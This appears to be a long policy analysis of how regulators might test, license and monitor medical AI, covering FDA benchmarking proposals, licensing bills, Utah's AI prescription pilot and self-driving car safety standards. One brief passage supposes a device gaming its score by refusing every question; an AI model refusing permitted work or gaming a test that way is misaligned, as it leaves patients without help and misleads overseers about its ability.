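These tests assess understanding in the third sense, as observable abilities. None determines whether the device understands medicine in Searle's sense, and none requires anyone to look inside the model. Several of these abilities are what a supervisor would have in mind if she said that a trainee understood his patients. She would expect him to notice danger in a patient's muddled account, ask for missing information, know when he was unsure and hand over cases beyond his training.

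Information gathering is the most useful addition, because licensing exams usually present facts that have already been collected. A tester could open with only "I have a bad headache" and score whether the assistant asks how suddenly the pain began before giving any advice.

A device is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. Suppose the assistant is perfectly calibrated and tells each of 1,000 people that it is 90% sure they don't have an emergency. If it advises them all to stay at home, it gives that advice to 100 people who do have one. Calibration helps only if the device also defers at the right point, which is presumably why the FDA put the two together.

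The scope element penalises refusals as well as overstepping. Otherwise a device could get full marks by declining every question.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of the specific tasks in the device's intended use, such as gathering relevant information, recognising when to escalate and responding to new facts. That list is very close to the FDA's own, so much of the disagreement is about the label, which matters if it affects what people infer from a pass. A device's pass is weaker evidence of untested abilities than a doctor's, so a regulator would be wise to approve a device only for tasks the manufacturer has tested.

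Manufacturers would fix the scoring rules and the pass mark before testing. That would settle whether advice to "see a doctor today" counts as an error in an emergency, a choice that greatly changed the measured failure rate in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain how manufacturers should derive the pass mark for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. She thinks that question arguably comes before the others.

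The people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics reports that the FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. This independence prevents conflicts of interest but not shared mistakes. If the grading model and the device were trained on the same outdated advice from the same websites, the grading model will mark that advice as correct. Clinicians would have to check a sample of the grading model's marks, including answers it passed.

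### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not predict how a device performs in clinical use. It therefore adds a second stage, clinical confirmation, and describes five possible forms. In order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients, they are:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs in a live clinic, but nobody uses its outputs in patient care.
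3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's answers on real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow what happens when people use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A device would not always need a prospective study, since the form of evaluation would depend on its intended use and risk. But for a triage assistant, the five forms also test different things. Retrospective evaluation can hardly test information gathering, because past patients can't reply to a follow-up question. Shadow deployment uses current cases, but no patient sees the advice, so it can't show whether patients would misread what they were told. Actors can answer questions, but they work from a script probably written by someone with medical knowledge.

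The first two forms would miss most of the communication failures seen in the Oxford trial. For an assistant that patients use alone, only a prospective study with real users tests the whole process. For a tool that drafts advice for a nurse, shadow deployment could be enough to begin with. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

Sample size is an unsolved problem, and the FDA asks for help with it. For a manufacturer to be 95% confident that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the assistant must be tested on about 300 emergencies without missing any. If one user in twenty has an emergency, that takes about 6,000 conversations. If the assistant missed even one emergency, the manufacturer would have to collect more.

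Lenz says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and wonders whether the new terms help. The proposal mainly adds a list of abilities to test.

### What counts as good enough

The FDA suggests setting the pass mark by comparing the device either with the median practising clinician or with what an expert panel agrees is proper care, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two complications. The reference clinician could be a generalist or a specialist, and some devices may need to be judged together with the clinician using them.

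These choices can reverse a verdict. Suppose a triage assistant misses 80 of every 1,000 emergencies. The figures below are invented.

| Comparator | Emergencies missed per 1,000 | Result for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus of an expert panel | 0, because the panel defines the right answer | Fails, unless the FDA allows a margin |
| Median specialist | 50 | Fails |
| Median generalist | 100 | Passes |

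The figures change again when the generalist and the assistant are assessed as a pair. Suppose she sends a patient to hospital whenever either she or the assistant suspects an emergency. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only about 8 in 1,000, though they also raise more false alarms. If she just adopts the assistant's advice, they miss 80. The same device can therefore be part of an excellent team or a mediocre one, and the team has to be tested to find out which.

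The median clinician is also a stricter standard than the borderline candidate on a licensing exam, since half of all clinicians fall below the median. One reason to ask more of a device is that a popular assistant with a blind spot repeats the same mistake with everyone who uses it, while a doctor endangers only her own patients. An average error rate can hide a blind spot, so the assistant should have to match clinicians on each important kind of emergency, not just overall.

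For a patient at home at two in the morning, the realistic alternative to an AI assistant may be a search engine. An assistant that does no better than a search engine offers patients little, even if it outscores the median clinician on written cases. The models in the Oxford trial did no better when people had to choose how to respond. If no clinician is available, an assistant somewhat worse than the median clinician could still help. The FDA would learn more by asking for comparisons with both the median clinician and the alternative patients realistically have.

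### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after it

The most contested idea the FDA raises is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer does more postmarket monitoring, meaning checks on how the product performs once it is authorised and in use. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate them too.

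Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that large studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. That cost is real, though Innolitics has reason to stress it because it consults for such companies.

The argument is right about what monitoring can find, but monitoring finds a problem only after somebody has been harmed or nearly harmed. It can also be slow. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations a week, 500 of them emergencies, and after some change the share of emergencies it misses rises from 2% to 6%, or 20 more patients every week. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week will see about ten emergencies. Even at the higher rate, there is a better than even chance that none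 of the ten is a miss.

Reviewers would do better to follow up the patients whom the assistant told to stay at home and see who turned up in hospital. That requires combining the manufacturer's conversations with the hospital's outcomes, so it matters who has to do the monitoring, and the parties disagree about that. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care providers have been pressing the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers may well be best at evaluating the software, but they need someone else to tell them about hospital admissions.

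Existing reports of harm are too crude for this kind of assessment. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA in an earlier consultation that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury and death. The AHA suggested also measuring whether an algorithm remains stable and how its training data differ from the patients it is now used on.

So the trade makes sense where errors do little damage and are discovered quickly, as with the poison ivy rash, but much less sense for chest pain. There, shadow deployment provides most of what supporters of monitoring want, namely current data from real clinics, without exposing patients to the advice.

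British recommendations of September 2026 liken medical AI to learner drivers, which suggests a stage between shadow deployment, in which the device has no effect on care, and early release. A learner practises on real roads, but beside a qualified driver who can intervene. Similarly, a nurse would approve each of a triage assistant's recommendations before the patient sees it, until her corrections become rare enough to justify letting the assistant work alone. This would protect patients better than an early release, but it fails if the nurse stops reading carefully after the first few hundred correct answers. The regulator should therefore insert some known errors and check whether she catches them.

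### When the model changes underneath the device

Unlike a learner driver who passes a test, a medical device that passes an assessment may be different the next day. Many manufacturers will build on a foundation model from another company, which can update the model at any time. The manufacturer could then be selling a device that behaves differently from the one the FDA authorised, without having changed anything itself. The FDA had raised the problem of changing foundation models with its advisers before writing the paper.

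The original benchmark results could serve as a baseline, with the tests repeated after each change. Some changes could go into a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes planned modifications and the FDA approves them together with the device. Hall Render notes that such plans suit changes that can be specified beforehand, which generally excludes an outside developer's next update. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

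Manufacturers need to repeat the benchmark after each update, but that isn't sufficient. An update could change how the device handles unusual patients without changing its benchmark score, just as models with similar exam scores performed very differently on altered questions. A manufacturer that reruns the same cases after every update will also tend to keep changes that happen to suit those cases. New test cases would reduce both problems, and a contract that lets the manufacturer stay on the old version would give it time to run them.

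The FDA is also considering voluntary "master files", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about it. A device manufacturer could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known ways of failing and the developer's commitments about updates. It wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers may not have much incentive to take part.

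These files are the only part of the proposal that covers the model's internals, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a description of its architecture about how it classifies a headache as an emergency. The lists of known failures would be more useful, because reviewers could use them to choose what to test.

### Comments and legal doubts

The FDA had received more than 500 comments on its proposal when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them, and the advice conflicted. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device firms among the commenters. Some of the disagreements predate the proposal. When the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach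 to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, January 2025) described a similar split. AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to approval.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI, which fits the FDA's grid. But under the headline "don't call it doctor", the AMA also clearly distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. Borrowing tests from medical training is consistent with that distinction, as long as a device that passes them isn't treated as a kind of clinician.

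Some of the legal doubts arise from the same distinction, because individual states license American doctors while the FDA authorises products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. A state medical board might reasonably think that software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself also falls under its authority.

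Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before approval fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring afterwards may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has said before that later data could make up for some uncertainty at approval, but that in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. That reluctance seems sensible while the powers are in doubt. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence in exchange for monitoring it couldn't enforce, it would give up its best chance to demand proof, and patients would have to rely on the manufacturer to keep its promise to monitor.

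## Granting AI a licence to practise medicine or law

Several proposals since 2025 would give medical AI a licence like a doctor's, instead of relying only on the FDA. A licence would have practical advantages that device authorisation lacks. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* explains that federal misbranding laws require a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. The medical reference service epocrates reports that there is no reimbursement category for care delivered without a clinician.

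But a doctor's licence also identifies someone a patient can sue and a medical board can discipline. An AI system could meet every standard of competence without there being any such person, so anyone who wants to license one has to explain who that person would be.

### Exams, a residency and a limited licence

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing clinical AI roughly as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Device rules work best for a tool with one manufacturer and a narrow job, such as classifying spots on a lung scan. A generative product can do many jobs. It may also combine one company's foundation model with a second company's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, so that nobody is clearly responsible for the result. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania,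 sets out the stages of their plan:

1. The system takes tests of predefined competencies, the equivalent of a doctor's national board exams.
2. Accredited health systems try it under supervision, in a kind of residency.
3. A licence lists the functions it may perform, for which patients, how independently, and how a clinician must supervise each one.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally. It monitors the results and can switch the system off.
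5. The system retakes updated benchmarks every year, and the licensing board reviews its clinical performance.
6. The board handles complaints. It can put the system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

The residency and the local checks cover much of what exams miss, since they show how the system works with real patients and staff. Under the plan, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when a system performs high-risk functions or has a restricted licence, and the developer is liable when it works more independently on lower-risk functions. Medical Dialogues reports that this division is meant to make an insurance market for AI possible.

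It also gives developers a reason to keep a supervisor in name only. If their liability begins where supervision ends, they can sell a nearly autonomous system as a supervised one and leave responsibility for its errors with a nurse who approves hundreds of recommendations a day. An editorial published with the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "clever thought experiment" and lists among its problems that it is difficult to define who is responsible.

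*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how licensing would work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

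A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify systems. Its decisions would bind the states, but states would keep control of matters such as supervision and scope of practice.

Requiring a median score is stricter than requiring a pass, but today's models exceed the median so easily that hardly any would fail. The decision to license a model would therefore depend almost entirely on the supervised period, including how many patients it covered and what error rate counted as adequate. This is a problem for Bergman's own example, a clinic without doctors, because nobody there could review the cases. Doctors elsewhere could review them remotely. Moving the trial to a better-staffed hospital would be less satisfactory, since Bergman insists on local validation. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for spotting dangerous infections, as proof that a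 vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital's patients.

### Whether a doctor should check every decision

Emanuel went further in August 2026, when *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) argued that AI working alone is likely to give better care than either doctors or doctors helped by AI. The paper limits the claim to cognitive work, such as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and managing chronic disease. Two of its four authors, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, have a financial interest in the conclusion. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health, a telehealth company.

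They argue that a doctor who checks a very good system may make its results worse. Suppose the system gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor who reviews them all catches half of those errors, but she also wrongly overrules the system in 3% of the 960 cases it got right. She removes 20 errors and adds about 29. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to wrongly overrule the system in less than about 2% of the cases it got right.

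Requiring a physician to approve every AI decision could harm patients if she adds more errors than she removes. But some errors do more harm than others. If she catches 20 missed emergencies and adds 29 unnecessary trips to hospital, her review may still save lives. Doctors could also review only the cases where the system is unsure or where a mistake would do the most harm.

The premise that AI alone is already better is less well supported. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points out that much of the evidence measures steps in care, often with simulated patients, and that better steps don't always produce healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial didn't test AI alone, because the system advised clinicians, but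 it shows that a regulator who licenses a system based on the quality of its recorded plans could overestimate the benefit to patients.

Wachter co-wrote the licensing proposal with Emanuel but disagrees with him. Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* treats AI-aided doctors as the highest tier of care and AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". The two can still support the same licence, because it would test which of them is right for each function. A doctor could also remain responsible without taking part in each decision, just as a hospital's head of pharmacy answers for thousands of prescriptions that she never sees.

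### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has already let an AI system do some of a doctor's work without a licence of this kind. In December 2025, the state began a pilot with the company Doctronic, suspending some of its rules under a regulatory sandbox. Fortune (2026) describes the pilot as the first in the United States to give an AI clinical authority without human oversight. The system checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals straight to a pharmacy. State officials hope it will cut costs and stop patients from running out of medicine, particularly in rural areas.

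AlgeriaTech's *The World's First AI Prescriber Goes Live* reports that the pilot is to last 12 months and covers 190 common drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, in supplies of 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to ChatAI's *Utah Lets AI Renew Prescriptions in First-of-Its-Kind Pilot Program*. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each category of medicine before the system may handle that category alone.

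If reviewers found no serious errors in those 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. That still allows for about 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals, so the review can expose a bad system but can't establish that a system is very safe.

Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug, and even a similar figure for renewals would be hard to interpret. If doctors would refuse 2 renewals in 100, a program that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time and miss every patient who needed to stop. Utah would learn far more from the share of those patients that the system identifies.

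Doctors' groups worry about patients whose health changes between refills, or whose other doctors add a drug that interacts with the first. People could also lie to the chatbot to get medicines they want to misuse. Researchers cited by the Winship Cancer Institute say the chatbot may be unsuitable for drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment, and ask whether it should have gone through FDA review. Another commentary on Penn LDI's site complains of a pattern in which companies write their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and launch first.

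These are good reasons to check more cases, but a fair comparison would be with current practice. Some doctors renew a routine prescription after a glance at the record, and some patients stop taking their pills because they can't get an appointment.

Utah residents could still get refills from Doctronic in July 2026, when the Associated Press (2026) reported on the dispute. The 12 months are due to end around the turn of the year. The state has also approved a pilot with Legion Health for psychiatric medicines. DevStyler reports that this system can only renew existing prescriptions for approved maintenance drugs. It can't change doses or handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must refer many cases to a clinician.

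### The Cicero and ALEC bills

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded Palantir, wants states to replace such exceptions with a permanent licence. It published version 2.1 of its model AI Clinical Services Act on 25 September 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions that year, but neither state passed one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, explains the new text.

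The bill would license a company, as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", to treat patients through software that may diagnose and prescribe without a human reviewing each case. A new company would get a provisional licence for two years. It would move to a full licence when its performance met or exceeded that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on the first application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on the basis of its sworn statement.

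Courts judge negligence under the prudent-provider standard by asking what a careful doctor would have done for a particular patient. The standard needs much more detail to measure a system's overall performance, because a good average can hide mistakes that no careful doctor would make.

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* defends the bill by arguing that patients already use unsupervised consumer apps, whereas the bill's providers would carry malpractice insurance. It presents the 90-day limit as a cure for bureaucratic delay. The delay is a real problem, and a provisional licence brings supervision and reporting duties. But issuing the licence automatically is a bad remedy, because it could expose patients to a system whose evidence no official has read. A state could instead refund the fee or let the company ask a court to order a decision.

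The limits on liability are harder to defend. The bill caps the non-economic damages that companies in the provisional stage can owe. These damages compensate patients for harms such as pain and disability, rather than for lost wages and medical bills. Patients would therefore have the least protection when the system was least proven. Retired people would lose the most, since they have few wages to claim. Each company must also name a physician as medical director, who would have no "per-se professional liability" for the AI's outputs. That phrase seems to allow lawsuits against directors for their own carelessness, though Bihorac reads it as shielding them.

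The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a very similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which isn't yet an official ALEC model policy. The draft creates the same type of provider and a nine-member advisory board appointed by the governor, with four licensed health professionals, four experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety, and one member of the public. The January version of the Cicero Institute's bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, had an independent board of eleven instead.

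Both ALEC's draft and version 2.1 require two-thirds of the board to approve any rule that materially restricts what these providers may do. On a board of nine that means six votes, so the health professionals and the public member couldn't pass such a safety rule even if they all agreed. ALEC's draft also requires the board to issue written findings with substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and to choose the least restrictive rule that would address it. For a new kind of system, much of that evidence would come only from patients the system had already harmed.

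A triage assistant would be hard to classify under ALEC's draft. The draft requires a licence for software that advises on critical or urgent conditions if people rely on it instead of independent judgment, but not for software that only advises on preventive, chronic or non-critical conditions. The assistant's job is to find out which kind of condition a patient has. If it failed to ask how suddenly a headache began, its operator could argue that it had advised on a non-critical case. Requiring a licence for triage itself would be simpler.

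### What the AMA would license

The AMA also uses the word "licensure", but in a narrower sense. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI systems that take on clinical functions, with the principle that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework uses four questions to settle which tasks a system may do, in what situations, and who is accountable. A footnote defines licensure as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". In November the AMA announced a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician.

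These positions are compatible. The AMA could support a licence for software to renew blood-pressure drugs while opposing one that made the software a doctor. Bressman and colleagues also propose a licence for listed functions, despite the word "practitioner" in their paper's title, so their position is closer to the AMA's than to the Cicero Institute's.

Other AMA policy leaves less room for autonomy. A June 2026 resolution, quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), calls for laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and for the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous systems. Older policy, reproduced in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), calls for a qualified physician who can override the AI in medical decisions, with few exceptions. Under that older policy, the developer of a system that acts autonomously must accept liability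 for its failures and misdiagnoses.

The AMA represents doctors, whose income depends partly on who else may do their work. The Cicero Institute's bill alludes to this when it says that oversight must not protect the economic interests of traditional professions. Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions serve AI companies. Since both sides have interests to protect, their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

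The AMA's distinction becomes weaker as a system gains authorisation for more functions. A system authorised to take histories might later gain authorisation to diagnose, order tests and prescribe. It would then do much of a family doctor's work without a licence to practise medicine, and the remaining difference would lie mainly in who is responsible for that work.

### A law firm that works through AI

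In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its system drafts documents such as demand letters and court claims. The client must approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The firm must carry insurance like any other law firm, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

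The regulator licensed a firm whose staff included people who could lose their right to practise, so it didn't have to decide whether software could be a solicitor. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) suggests a stronger version, in which a credential would make its holder strictly liable for the AI work she signs, so she would have to pay for harm even if she had been careful. That would give her a powerful reason to turn down a system she couldn't check.

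Medicine can't copy the arrangement exactly. A debt claim puts a limited sum of money at risk, which insurance can replace, and the other side will usually point out a mistake to the court. A patient wrongly told to stay at home may have nobody to point out the mistake, and insurance can't make up for a death. Many American states also restrict companies from practising medicine, which is one reason the Cicero Institute's January bill would waive those rules.

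### Duty, discipline and redress

Bihorac objects to the Cicero bill because a doctor's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, whereas the bill's licence binds a company while software makes the decision. Better test scores wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns duties to the patient, punishment for breaking them and compensation for harm. A medical licence already depends on more than skill, since a surgeon can lose hers for fraud without becoming any less skilful.

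Proof that the system understood medicine wouldn't show that patients could rely on it either. A disgraced surgeon may still understand surgery well, but patients can't rely on her. The law also doesn't require understanding before it imposes a duty, since companies have duties although hardly anyone thinks a company is conscious. It is therefore right to leave understanding out of this part of the decision, as the competence-only view does, but wrong to treat competence as enough.

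Defenders of licensing can reply that firms can take on all three responsibilities. Firms are often better placed than individuals to compensate patients. A large insured company can pay more than most doctors and can't retire or leave the state to avoid a claim, though a small one can go bankrupt. A patient may still struggle to find out whether the hospital, the company that sold the product or the developer of the underlying model was at fault. The AMA's liability brief of October 2026 would divide responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". That is a sensible way for the parties to share the cost, but an injured patient shouldn't have to wait for them to settle it before she is compensated. A licence could require one firm to pay her in full and let it recover what it can from the others.

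Firms can owe duties too. The Cicero Institute's January bill would impose a duty of loyalty and forbid a provider to steer patients towards treatments for financial gain. A regulator can enforce such rules by inspecting the system's records. It can also rerun an old case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a doctor's memory. The firm's explanation of why the system gave bad advice may be unreliable, as some doctors' explanations of their own mistakes are.

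The reply is weakest on discipline. The threat of losing her licence makes a doctor careful, but it has no comparable effect on software, so it has to work on the people who build and run the system. They may treat fines as a business cost, or close one company and open another. The law can partly fix this by naming people whose own careers are at risk, as the solicitors' regulator did. Those people must also have the power to stop the system, or they will only take the blame for other people's decisions. Making a medical director liable under the bill does little to protect patients if she can't switch off an unsafe model.

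Suspending the licence would stop a dangerous system everywhere at once, whereas suspending one doctor leaves others with the same bad habit still practising. But the power may be hard to use, because if a third of a state's patients got their heart medicine through one system, switching it off overnight could do more damage than the fault. The January bill would require companies to have wind-down plans that keep care going. A regulator should test such a plan before letting the system grow that large, because otherwise the threat of suspension won't be credible.

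## Driverless cars and the standard of the careful, competent driver

Robotaxis already operate under an arrangement much like the one reformers want for medical AI, in which a company answers for the system and a regulator can limit where it operates. They also have a long record of performance in use, which medical AI lacks. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If measured competence can settle any decision to deploy AI, it should be able to settle the decision to deploy robotaxis.

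### Britain's self-driving test

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The result depends on the location and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for city streets. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that "autonomously" means nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings to step in immediately. A system that steers itself while the driver watches the road doesn't qualify.

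The Transport Secretary applies the test with the help of a statement of safety principles. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), these principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which had reviewed the law beforehand, consulted on three possible standards:

1. The safety of a careful, competent person at the wheel.
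2. The safety of someone who never causes a crash through their own fault.
3. Better safety overall than the average driver provides.

The third standard is the easiest to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The second is probably the hardest, since even careful drivers sometimes cause crashes. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

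In June 2026 the government published draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. They make the careful and competent driver the minimum standard and describe ten kinds of behaviour to look for. These include obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks, predicting hazards, responding safely to instructions from emergency services, and driving autonomously only within the limits of the car's design. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining such a driver more concretely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

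Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined to set one because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results and collision figures arrive too late for a decision about a new car. It also left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere. In that respect, the draft is very close to the competence-only view.

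The government assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in the assessment, automated vehicles as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. As with medical exams, this inference is more reliable for people than for machines, because a person who has some of the relevant skills tends to have the others. The Act requires an annual report on how the cars perform, which could show that the assumption is wrong, but only after the cars are on the road.

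The Act also sets out who is legally responsible for the driving. A "user-in-charge" is someone in the car who could take control but isn't doing so. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that responsibility passes to new legal entities. An authorised self-driving entity must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, and a licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge.

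Most of this has yet to start, and no self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Britain. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

### California's permits

California already has driverless cars on its roads and regulates them mainly in stages. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules the department adopted in April. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy commercially. A company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware,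 software and operations are safe. Charging fares needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which approved a filing by Waymo in August 2026.

The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size or the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars operate, so it can respond to one weakness without closing the whole service. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. Companies can also lose their permits. According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, and one company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing.

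### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of causing a death on every mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without causing a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate of deaths per mile is below 3/*n*. The earlier figures for talking toys and prescription renewals come from the same rule.

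In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to American roads. The death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

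One death raises the requirement considerably. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes judging a fleet by the upper confidence limit when it has had between zero and ten fatal crashes. For the 2016 death rate, the standard formula for rare events gives these distances:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
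| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just finding an upper limit, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, one participant points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years. But a fleet that large is already a deployment, so its miles can't be the evidence for allowing it.

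Even for injuries, which are far more common than deaths, the 50,000 miles California requires are very few. A car that completed them without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. The mileage requirement can help identify a terrible car, but the argument that a car is safe must rest almost entirely on the safety case.

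### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures below cover driverless miles up to June 2026. The two totals are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the human column shows how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
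| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers start with crashes reported to the police in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only crashes involving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and divide the number of crashes by the miles such vehicles drove there. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy parts of a city have more crashes. For injury crashes, they raise the human rate to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

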